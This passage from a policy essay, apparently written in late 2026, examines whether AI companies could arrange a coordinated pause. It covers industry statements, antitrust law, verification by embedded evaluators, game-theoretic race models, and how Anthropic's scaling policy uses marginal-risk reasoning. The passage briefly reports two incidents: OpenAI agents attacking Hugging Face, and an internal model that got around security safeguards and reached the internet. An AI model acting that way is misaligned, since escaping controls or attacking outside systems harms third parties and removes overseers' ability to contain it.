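This is a good argument against expecting rivals to copy a company that quits, but a much weaker one against an agreement. A company that would welcome a competitor's exit might still accept a rule that bound everyone, and a government could impose it on a company that refused. Karnofsky himself says the only way to get really safe would be for everyone to have to follow the same rules.

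"Very little" correlation could also be enough to matter. In the earlier example with a careful and a reckless developer, deploying was worse than abstaining if the rival had more than about a 6% chance of following. Wiblin asked whether the remaining companies might feel less pressure and slow down. Karnofsky thought most of the effect would come from having fewer people working on capabilities. He may be right, but in some of the race models described earlier, rivals slow down in response to a competitor's restraint.

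Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president, a conflict of interest that gives readers reason to look for other evidence about what AI companies want. For July 2025, that evidence mostly supports him. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked all laboratories to pause training runs for six months, and Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that none did. According to Axios, no frontier company explicitly called for a global pause mechanism until June 2026.

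Karnofsky's example of successful pressure also suggests that a voluntary pause would have been hard to get. Campaigners funded by Open Philanthropy persuaded many food companies to promise cage-free eggs, sometimes after a protest by about ten people. They succeeded because the promise cost the companies little, whereas a pause in frontier training is about the most expensive promise an AI company could make.

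### What the companies offered in 2026

In a statement on 4 June 2026, which Felstead quotes, Anthropic wrote that if systems existed to verify a slowdown, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", as long as other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. In principle, if each of the few leading companies made the same conditional promise and inspectors could check it, this would produce a pause without any company having to go first.

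OpenAI wanted governments to decide on AI safeguards. The day before Anthropic's statement, it published a plan for federal rules, which MLex's *OpenAI says democratic governments need to determine AI safeguards* (2026) summarises. A few days after the statement, it proposed an international body that could slow frontier development when necessary. Daily Sabah points out that OpenAI had already been calling for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency since 2023.

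ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* objects that neither company had called for a slowdown. That is correct, since both were asking for the ability to slow down later. There were also doubts about motive. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed only days before for a stock-market listing at a valuation near $1 trillion. Anthropic may have been sincere, but its offer depended on developers in other countries believing it.

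The July statement *Pacing the Frontier* is stronger evidence against Karnofsky's picture because of who signed it. The 1,171 signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and Amodei. These people think the risks are real. But the signatories asked the American government only to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune (2026) that "they don't want a pause", only the option of one.

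OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks in August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and to early evidence that a coming model might reach the company's "critical" threshold for cyberattack skills. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold after the two weeks, but the company stressed that it had not paused all research, training or products. In September it delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026).

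Early that month OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (2026) reports that he wanted voluntary slowdowns to become "commonplace" until the industry had safety standards.

Amodei published a three-step plan the following weekend:

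1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He added that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, also responded favourably.

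By mid-September 2026, the heads of three leading American companies had said that AI development needed to slow down. Karnofsky had described a very different industry 14 months earlier. But public support is easy to give, and they supported pacing development rather than pausing it.

### The governments' answers, and Amodei's

The American government could have imposed a slowdown on all these companies at once but chose not to. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with no legal force. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

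The United States and China also had some contact on AI that month. Amodei welcomed an incident hotline between the two governments and the White House's steps to encourage further cooperation. A hotline could help the two sides explain an accident or ask about a suspicious training run, but it doesn't limit what anyone may build.

Amodei thinks the easiest agreement to reach with China would be a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He thinks joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country with a deterrent.

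In an essay on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. He also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

Whether a pause is desirable and whether it is feasible are separate questions. Two of the three reasons Amodei gives are about desirability: AI has great benefits, and he thinks it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed the second. Only the third reason, that authoritarian states must not build AI first, has much to do with feasibility, and it is mainly an objection to a pause that those states don't join. As the head of a leading company, Amodei is also one of the people whose agreement a pause would need, so his view that a pause is undesirable is evidence that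 too few parties want one.

The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the OpenAI essay *People must remain in control of the future*. The essay proposes limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people, but also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

### The antitrust problem

American companies that agreed among themselves to pause might violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts assess most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they condemn a few kinds, such as deals to restrict output, without considering any justification. Felstead warns that a court could treat a coordinated pause as such a deal, because rival companies would be agreeing to hold back their products.

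A safety defence might fail even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI, since the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people outside the transactions. But companies would have to risk years of litigation to find out, with triple damages if they lost.

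The antitrust risk depends on how the pause is designed. If each company decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement to prosecute. A formal contract between developers carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still restrict another's output. The commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties for cheating that make a pause more credible also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

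A lawsuit followed Amodei's September essay within about ten days. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the suit claims that the four companies illegally coordinated to slow AI development and that this may have harmed paying subscribers. Whatever the suit's merits, company lawyers will have noticed how quickly it was filed.

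There are several ways around the problem:

- Congress could pass an exemption. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had tried to put a narrow one into the annual defence bill.
- The Justice Department could issue a business review letter, which tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a specific plan.
- Congress could require developers to stop at certain capability thresholds. Obeying a law isn't a conspiracy, so Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, and also the least likely in the near term.

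Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would help. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications".

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, also doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", or trying to keep competitors out. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it a ruse. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

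Antitrust law is therefore a serious obstacle to a private pact, but it gives governments little excuse for not arranging a pause. A company can still pause by itself, support a law that would bind everyone, or ask the Justice Department for a business review letter.

### What inspectors could have checked

Releases are public, so anyone can verify a pause on them. For a pause on work inside a company, the most promising method of verification is to use embedded evaluators. Amodei calls this the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable, and Anthropic had begun working with some embedded evaluators by November.

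In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the evaluators will be effective. Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent, but the government requires banks to have them. Karpf expects AI companies either to hire the evaluators away with much higher salaries or to outmatch them. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose books it audited.

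This is a good objection to relying on evaluators for years, but it matters less for a short halt. With on-site access and a laptop, even a junior evaluator hoping for a job at the company could probably tell whether it had started its next giant training run. It would be much harder to tell whether the company's researchers had found a better training method.

That difficulty is worse between countries. Inspectors can count chips and audit data centres, but an agreement also has to cover research. Experts were still working out how to check limits on research in June 2026, when *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* appeared. A month later, the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that the world lacked the tools.

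In Gan's model of a pause between two countries, imperfect inspections are enough if they make a secret advance not worth the risk. With Gan's assumed payoffs, this monitoring is worthwhile as long as a country would have more than 6.89 months to respond after the other began to cheat. If both countries also do verified safety research during the pause, cooperation can last 25.5 months instead of the 18.9 mentioned earlier.

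In the model, an agreement is harder to sustain between closely matched rivals. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. With the same payoffs, that agreement would fail from the first day. A verified deal with China is therefore easier to sustain while America keeps its large advantage in computing power.

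Two features of the model are reasons to be less optimistic about a pause. The model includes the resources used for monitoring but omits the security risk of letting a rival inspect one's data centres, which may be a large part of why arms-control agreements are rare. Even when cooperation is possible, racing remains an equilibrium, because if each country expects the other to race, both will.

### Whether the lead would survive

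American companies could stop for a while without losing their lead over China. Finke cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

A halted leader has more time than these figures suggest. In Gan's calibration, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. As the follower gets closer, it has less left to copy, so it takes 12 months to close a six-month gap.

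However, slowing down can also increase risk. Gan tests several pacing rules that apply only to the leading country while the follower races. A monthly ceiling on risk, or a compulsory wait before using new models for research, makes the leader's own development safer but raises the risk for the world as a whole. Both rules cause most of their delay late in the takeoff, when the follower can catch up at a high level of capability. Requiring the leader to spend fixed shares of its computing power on other things spreads the delay more evenly. These results are in tension with the AI Futures Project's view that extra time is most valuable near the end.

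Frontier companies within America are closer to each other. Amodei says they are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay is a real sacrifice for a company acting alone. If its American rivals stopped for the same six weeks, it would lose no ground to them.

### A brief pause, pacing and a long halt

The table gives answers for early December 2026. In the brief pause, the leading American companies stop training new frontier models for one to three months. Pacing means binding limits on the speed of development in the United States. The long halt is the global agreement that Scher and colleagues propose.

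| Question | Brief pause | Pacing | Long global halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did enough parties want it? | Possibly; two companies had each stopped some work alone | Several companies did, the White House didn't | No |
| Could they verify it? | Mostly, with evaluators inside companies | In part | Chips probably, research doubtful |
| Was it lawful? | Separate decisions yes, a private pact doubtful | Yes, if Congress imposed it | Yes, if governments agreed to it |
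| Would it hold against outsiders? | Yes | For about a year without China | Only with China, and if secret projects failed |
| Was it attainable? | Probably | Not yet, though plausible with a new law | No |

The case for the brief pause comes mostly from what OpenAI and Anthropic did separately. OpenAI stopped part of its training in August and again in September, and Anthropic put off its next model from November to January. Each accepted the risk that competitors would gain on it. They could have stopped in the same weeks, and lost less ground to competitors, if each had announced a date for its halt and invited others to do the same, though lawyers would want to vet the invitation. There is less evidence that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI would have joined, so "probably" may be too strong.

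In July 2025, even a brief pause was probably not attainable. No leading company had offered to stop, and embedded evaluators were still more than a year away. The biggest change since then is that companies have had alarming incidents and their leaders have begun to talk about them in public.

Pacing failed mainly because the White House didn't want it. The companies couldn't have limited one another's pace without legal risk, and a voluntary limit wouldn't have bound any company that preferred to race. But Amodei was already proposing legislation that included pacing, and a change of mind in Washington would remove the legal risk and bind the reluctant companies.

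The long halt fails on almost every count, as Scher and colleagues more or less accept. They suggest working up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. So the halt may be a reasonable standard for judging what governments do over the next decade, but no AI company could have brought it about in 2026.

The most attainable pause removes the least risk. Lifland reports an estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days. A joint delay of the same kind might not do much better. The very large reductions in risk come from slowdowns lasting years, so a critic who cites those reductions needs evidence that a slowdown of that length was attainable.

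### Obstacles that a developer helped to create

No developer can know in advance whether an attempt to arrange a pause will succeed. It can still ask what it would give up by not trying. Suppose the careful developer in the earlier example has a chance *a* of persuading its rival to pause with it, and will deploy as planned if it fails. The expected risk, in percentage points, is

5a + 20(1 − a) = 20 − 15a

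so not trying costs 15a points. If the chance is 10%, that is 1.5 points. The earlier safety specification allowed a deployment to add 0.1 points, and not trying costs more than that whenever the chance is above 1 in 150. A pause can therefore be very unlikely and still deserve a serious attempt, at least if the attempt itself is cheap.

This also helps with a company that cites a refusal it helped to cause. An obstacle counts in a developer's favour only to the extent that it would have existed anyway. Suppose a company lobbies against a law that would have bound everyone, and so cuts the chance of a pause from 10% to 2%. It can then truthfully say that trying for a pause would gain only 0.3 points. But if it had tried for a pause instead of lobbying against the law, the expected gain would have been 1.5 points, and it should be judged against that figure.

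Lobbying is the easier case to assess, but a company can also make others less willing to stop by competing hard, as Mowshowitz accuses Anthropic of doing. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over safety practices but "also accelerates the field". Anthropic therefore can't treat its rivals' speed as independent of its own actions, though most of them would presumably have raced anyway.

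Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, argued in a comment that Willison (2026) quotes that the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier research but let everyone else have access. The company could do this alone, and Howard says that the frontier, by definition, wouldn't advance. That is true only until a rival uses the model to build a better one, and the rival would then have to adopt the same rule. Howard doesn't want a slowdown, but he argues that companies which claim to want one could act on it. Anthropic's new 14-day wait before using a frontier model for capabilities research is a much weaker step in the same direction.

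Anthropic can answer the fifth question fairly well for pacing. It offered to slow down if others did, gave evaluators access, proposed legislation and delayed a model at some disadvantage to itself. OpenAI can also point to some evidence, including two pauses and its support for an international body. Neither company has a good answer for a full pause. Amodei calls it undesirable and Altman wants to keep building, so neither company can say that only other people's unwillingness prevented one.

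The companies are also partly responsible for how little officials trusted them. A company will struggle to persuade a regulator that a slowdown is urgent while it prepares what could be a record-breaking share offering, and Karpf notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to postpone Anthropic's. OpenAI, however, said it would not go public in 2026 while its safety work continued.

Evidence that a company tried to arrange a pause would be more convincing if the effort were expensive or specific. The company could publish dated draft terms for a joint halt, ask the Justice Department for a review letter on those terms, or hire professional negotiators to work only on the halt.

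## Reporting and using the result

A chief executive deciding whether to release a model and a legislator deciding what to require of every company can use the same four percentages, but they need different comparisons. In the two-developer example, the careful developer controls only its own decision. Deploying lowers the risk by 1 point if its rival deploys anyway and raises it by 2 points if the rival pauses, so the developer needs to forecast what the rival will do. The 15-point difference between the actual world and a coordinated pause doesn't help with this choice.

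Those 15 points do matter to anyone judging the industry, as long as the pause was attainable and worth the delay. On the earlier figure, a two-year delay would have lost 2% of V, so the two developers together did about 13% of V worse than they could have.

A government can change both developers' decisions, so it should look at the whole table. Stopping only the reckless developer would remove 13 of the 15 points. In November 2026, Amodei proposed legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI taking over the development of better AI), and the pacing of the frontier. The first three would mainly catch a reckless company, while the last two would also slow careful ones.

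The same figures can be used to estimate roughly how much advocacy for a joint pause a company should do. Raising the chance of a pause by seven percentage points would lower the expected risk by about one point, as much as the careful developer's deployment does. A company that cites this reduction in risk from its own deployment should therefore be able to describe its lobbying in as much detail as its safety research.

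### Company plans and industry-wide recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes a similar distinction. For each dangerous capability, one column gives the company's own plans and another gives what every frontier developer would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. This version took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current in early December.

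The two columns differ greatly for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats, start ambitious security projects, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish noteworthy findings. Under the industry-wide column, a developer would need a strong argument that the model won't make anyone who uses or steals it, even with a leading state's backing, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument would also have to cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive, and the possibility that the AI causes a catastrophe by itself. Anthropic will promote these recommendations but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

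If every developer had to make that argument before going ahead, this would resemble a coordinated pause that ends for each company when it can prove its case. Anthropic has in effect published a sketch of a pause baseline, but it didn't estimate the risk under that baseline.

The company also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering both absolute and marginal risk. In the first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February, "absolute" risk means the risk the industry would impose if all developers had models and practices similar to Anthropic's, rather than the total risk in the actual world.

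This measure gives a third comparison for the example. Suppose both developers were careful, each model added 2 points, and neither had any safety techniques to teach the other. The risk would be 5 + 2 + 2 = 9%. If both were reckless and each added 16 points, it would be 37%. Unlike the pause comparison, this measure distinguishes between the two developers, and it rises as more companies join the race. But the careful developer would report an absolute risk of 9% while everyone lived with a risk of 20%, so a reader who took "absolute" in its ordinary sense would be badly misled.

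### What "unavoidably" covers

Anthropic's policy allows the company to go ahead even when it judges the industry's absolute risk to be high. If its case rests partly on a marginal risk analysis, the Risk Report has to cover four more topics:

1. How Anthropic's models and safeguards compare with its competitors'.
2. How that comparison affected the risk assessment.
3. What benefits come from keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier.
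4. What the company did to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

If the analysis plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that appoints some of the directors) must explicitly approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it.

Under Anthropic's definition, quoted earlier, the analysis takes account of risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The careful developer can't remove its rival's danger by itself, but the two developers could have removed it together. If "unavoidably" is read strictly, to mean that nobody could have prevented the risk, and a pause was attainable, then only the 5% risk that remains under a pause counts as unavoidable. The definition then amounts to a comparison with a pause, and the careful developer's marginal risk is 15 points instead of −1.

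Anthropic presumably means risks that it can't prevent alone. That is a reasonable basis for a decision about its own models, but "unavoidably" is too strong a word for such risks, and Anthropic could prevent some of the danger from rivals on its own.

One example is danger that the company helped create. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi lists the ways Anthropic's August report acknowledges speeding up its competitors. Competitors train models on Claude's outputs, use Claude in their own development, pick up Anthropic's research, and attract investment because Anthropic has shown what is possible and profitable. thezvi adds that companies also push harder when they are behind. Suppose the reckless developer would have been 2 points less dangerous without a careful rival to copy and chase. If the careful developer had stayed out, the risk would then be 19% instead of 21%, so the careful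 developer's contribution would be +1 instead of −1.

The other example is the danger a rival would have stopped creating if the careful developer had halted. In the earlier calculation, deployment was the worse choice if the rival had at least about a 6% chance of following that halt.

None of the four extra topics requires Anthropic to say which risks it counted as unavoidable, or why, though the one on advocacy comes closest. A fifth topic would help, in which the company names the rivals it is relying on, says what a joint halt would have required, and estimates the chance of getting one. Directors would especially need outside advice on this, since the executives making the estimate work for a company that profits if the chance is low.

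### Whether a Risk Report has used the argument

No published Risk Report appears to have relied on marginal risk so far. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low, and the risks from sabotage by its models and from known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. It concluded that its work passed a cost-benefit test because the risks were low and being at the frontier let it do useful things, and neither reason depends on other developers' models being dangerous.

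Anthropic does use the race baseline when it assesses benefits. Its examples include making safety practices cheap enough for other developers to adopt, and informing governments about risks that rivals might play down. These are benefits compared with a world in which Anthropic leaves the frontier and others stay. They would be much smaller compared with one in which everyone had stopped. Anthropic wrote that this part of the report "may become more load-bearing if and when risks rise".

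Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models it released in September has since raised the company's assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August had already explained this change, but it still argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. thezvi notes that the report reaches the same cost-benefit conclusion as before and comments, "They would think that", although he also sees some merit in the benefits Anthropic lists.

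METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, partly agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Five days after that review, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It based this on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what its current models had done. The day before, it had said, with some uncertainty, that its newest model didn't meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the policy counts an expected doubling in the pace of progress as well as an observed one. Meeting the threshold doesn't by itself make the risk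 high, but it brings closer the day when Anthropic has to say in a Risk Report that the risk is high and might want to point to its rivals.

Readers may find that report hard to check. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision on Anthropic's website, and Anthropic kept METR from publishing some material, including the forecasts behind the decision. The policy requires outside review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, or if a report covers a model past the threshold and the public version omits so much that readers couldn't judge its conclusions. Anthropic's own executives, directors and trustees decide whether the public version omits that much.

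### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic has always had some exception for reckless rivals, and the exception has broadened over time. Williams and Freund trace its history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The original 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor heading for imminent global catastrophe. The second version let it lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. The third version, from February 2026, dropped the promise to pause whenever Anthropic couldn't keep risks acceptable, and moved the most demanding safeguards into its recommendations for the whole industry.

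Anthropic still makes two promises to delay, both for models past the automated-research threshold. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained, it will delay, if necessary, until its own precautions match or exceed theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race with at least one careless competitor. The careful developer in the example is in such a race, and Anthropic probably is too, given how close together the leading American companies are. The policy does say that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and the company has since taken a similar step. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that it has paused general releases of new advanced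 models so that its safety and security measures can keep up, as Amodei announced on 30 November. None of the competitor-related promises obviously required this.

Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he expected some people to be upset about the move away from "hard commitments". He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments.

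Williams and Freund were among those who disliked the change at first. They worried that it made the release of an unacceptably risky model more likely, because an actual pause would draw attention that a worrying report wouldn't. They came to think that Anthropic had three options: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. Using the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't, so they preferred dropping the promise. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that it had reached a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

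This is a fair defence of the policy's honesty, but Williams and Freund also identify a change that perhaps should worry them more. The old policy started with strong safeguards and let Anthropic weaken them if competitors did less. The new one starts with weaker safeguards and has Anthropic strengthen them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. With perfect information, the two rules could lead to much the same behaviour. In practice nobody knows exactly how well a rival protects its models, and that uncertainty, which used to be a reason to keep the safeguards, is now a reason not to add them.

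They also think Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation if, as its own reasoning goes, the problem is a failure of collective action that only regulation can fix. They made this criticism in the spring, and Amodei's proposals for legislation in November partly answer it.

### Joining an industry that ought to slow down

Someone who accepts both comparisons still has to decide what to do. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had studied AI risk at Open Philanthropy, explained his decision to join Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He gives a double-digit percentage chance that the technology Anthropic and similar companies are building will destroy humanity's future. He thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk, and that no company, Anthropic included, has a plan for building superintelligence that a prudent and coordinated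 civilisation would accept.

He joined Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models because he thought this might be the best way for him to help. He wasn't certain, but he thought it was plausible enough to try.

His criticism is consistent with his career decision because he uses a different comparison for each. He criticizes the industry by comparing it with a world that had coordinated, but he chose his job by comparing two worlds that differ only in whether he took it. If he had stayed away, the companies would have carried on. Someone could accept that comparison and still reject his decision, for example by arguing that respected critics make a company look safer than it is when they join it.

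*Claude's Constitution* (2026), the document in which Anthropic describes the values it wants its models to have, makes the same pair of judgements on behalf of the company. It says that a wiser and more coordinated civilisation would probably be developing advanced AI quite differently, with more caution and less commercial pressure. It describes Anthropic's strategy as a bet that taking part and trying to shape the technology is better than abstaining. It also says that the company takes full responsibility for its actions regardless. (Carlsmith helped to write the document, so this isn't independent support for his view.)

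The passage is unusually frank for a company document, but this kind of frankness requires little of the company. It includes no estimate of how much safer the wiser civilisation would be, and no account of what Anthropic would give up to get closer to it. A company could publish the same paragraph every year while developing AI as fast as it could. The passage would mean more alongside an estimate of the coordination gap and a list of what the company had done about it.

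### How standards slip

The race baseline is easiest to abuse when companies apply it repeatedly. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues warned about this erosion of standards in October 2025. Suppose each of two companies may weaken a safeguard if doing so adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to the risk, given what the other already offers. The first company slightly loosens its filter on weapons questions. Criminals move to its model, so the second company's stricter filter no longer prevents much, and loosening it to match adds almost no risk. The second company does so, then loosens its filter a little further, and the first company follows.

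After 30 such steps, the risk could be up to 3 points higher, even though neither company would have reported an increase above 0.1 points. A company can correct this by reporting the total change since a fixed date alongside the latest change.

If a rule lets companies copy their competitors' weaknesses, it should also make them copy their strengths. Under Anthropic's policy, if the company has strong evidence that a competitor has introduced a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, though it won't necessarily delay anything in the meantime. Williams and Freund welcome this commitment and hope other companies will adopt it. But they fear that companies which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will use its new policy as an excuse to weaken their own promises, without adding anything like the Risk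 Reports.

Another abuse is to use one baseline for the risks and a different one for the benefits. A company might count every disease that AI could cure as a benefit of its release, but count only the danger that its own model adds. If a rival would deploy anyway, most of those cures would arrive without the company's release. Anthropic's February report mostly avoids this mistake, since the benefits it claims come from having Anthropic in particular at the frontier.

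### Condemning everyone alike

The pause baseline has the opposite fault. It gives both developers the same score, so when the careful one spends money on safeguards, its rival's score improves just as much. If regulators, journalists and prospective employees all used that score, a company would have little reason to spend money on safety beyond caring about the outcome.

Public pressure based on this score could increase the risk, because a developer that cares about its critics is more likely to give in to them. If critics condemn both developers equally and only the careful one withdraws, the risk rises from 20% to 21%. Critics who want a pause would do better to press both developers to support a binding one, and to judge each by how its own conduct affects the risk.

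Amodei's hope that rivals will copy Anthropic's practices to attract staff depends on such differences between companies. He asks recruits who came because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says a few such messages make those companies much more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company's influence, but the mechanism is plausible. It would stop working if candidates thought all AI companies were equally bad.

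### A one-page report

The table shows how the careful developer might report its decision. The central figures come from the example, and the ranges and circumstances are also invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to release a new frontier model in January |
| What counts | Any AI catastrophe in the next ten years, whoever's model causes it |
| Pause used for comparison | Both developers stop training and releasing new frontier models for two years, with evaluators inside both companies, and then resume |
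| Risk if both pause | 5% (range 2% to 10%) |
| Risk if only this developer deploys | 7% (3% to 13%) |
| Risk if only the rival deploys | 21% (10% to 35%) |
| Risk if both deploy | 20% (9% to 34%) |
| Added by this release if the rival deploys | −1 point (−3 to +2) |
| Added by this release if the rival pauses | +2 points (+1 to +4) |
| Coordination gap | 16 points (6 to 27) |
| Added by both developers compared with a pause | +15 points (5 to 26) |
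| Risk if every developer acted like this one | 9% |
| Benefits | Small for this release, since the rival's model offers most of them. A joint pause would cost about 2% of the value at stake and save about 15% |
| Why the rival's conduct is taken as given | The rival refused a joint halt in November. The chance that it would follow a halt by this developer alone is about 3% |
| Efforts to change that | Draft terms for a joint halt published in October; support for a law binding both companies; no lobbying against such limits |
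| Conclusion | Releasing the model is probably about as safe as withholding it. Both companies' releases together are much more dangerous than a joint pause |
| What would reverse the decision | More than a 6% chance that the rival would follow a halt, or more than a one-in-three chance that it will pause anyway |
| Approval | The board, because the case depends on the rival. An outside reviewer saw the full version |

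The conclusion is deliberately weaker than "our release makes the world safer". With a 3% chance that the rival would follow, the expected benefit of deploying falls from 1 point to about half a point, and the estimated effect of the release ranges from helpful to harmful. A company with these figures would have to justify the release mostly by its benefits, which are also small.

The range for the −1 is much narrower than the ranges for the 20% and 21% it comes from. Someone who underestimates the danger of the rival's model makes nearly the same mistake in both figures, so most of the error cancels in the subtraction. Estimating the difference directly, by asking what this release would change, is therefore better than making two separate guesses and subtracting them. Much less of the error cancels in the coordination gap, because the rival's model is in only one of the two worlds being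 compared.

A one-sentence summary should include both results, because a press office will be tempted to report only the small effect of its company's release, and a campaigner only the higher joint risk. The summary could say, "Our release probably changes the risk very little, but we and our competitor are together running a risk about 15 points higher than if we had both stopped."

### A reviewer's checklist

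Someone reviewing such a report, whether a director, a regulator or an outside evaluator, could ask:

1. Does the report give the risk in all four worlds, up to the same date and with ranges?
2. Does the race baseline allow for rivals that copied this company, hurried because of it, or would have slowed down with it?
3. Do the risks and the benefits use the same comparison world?
4. Which dangers does the company treat as unavoidable, who couldn't avoid them, and what is the evidence?
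5. Would the company have gone ahead without pointing to its rivals? If not, who approved the decision?
6. How much have the company's releases and weakened safeguards added in total since a fixed date?
7. Does the sign of the company's own contribution change anywhere within the stated range?
8. What has the company done to make a joint pause or slowdown more likely, and has it opposed one anywhere?
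9. Did the outside reviewer see the forecasts and figures on which the conclusion depends, and was the reviewer free to say what was missing from the public version?
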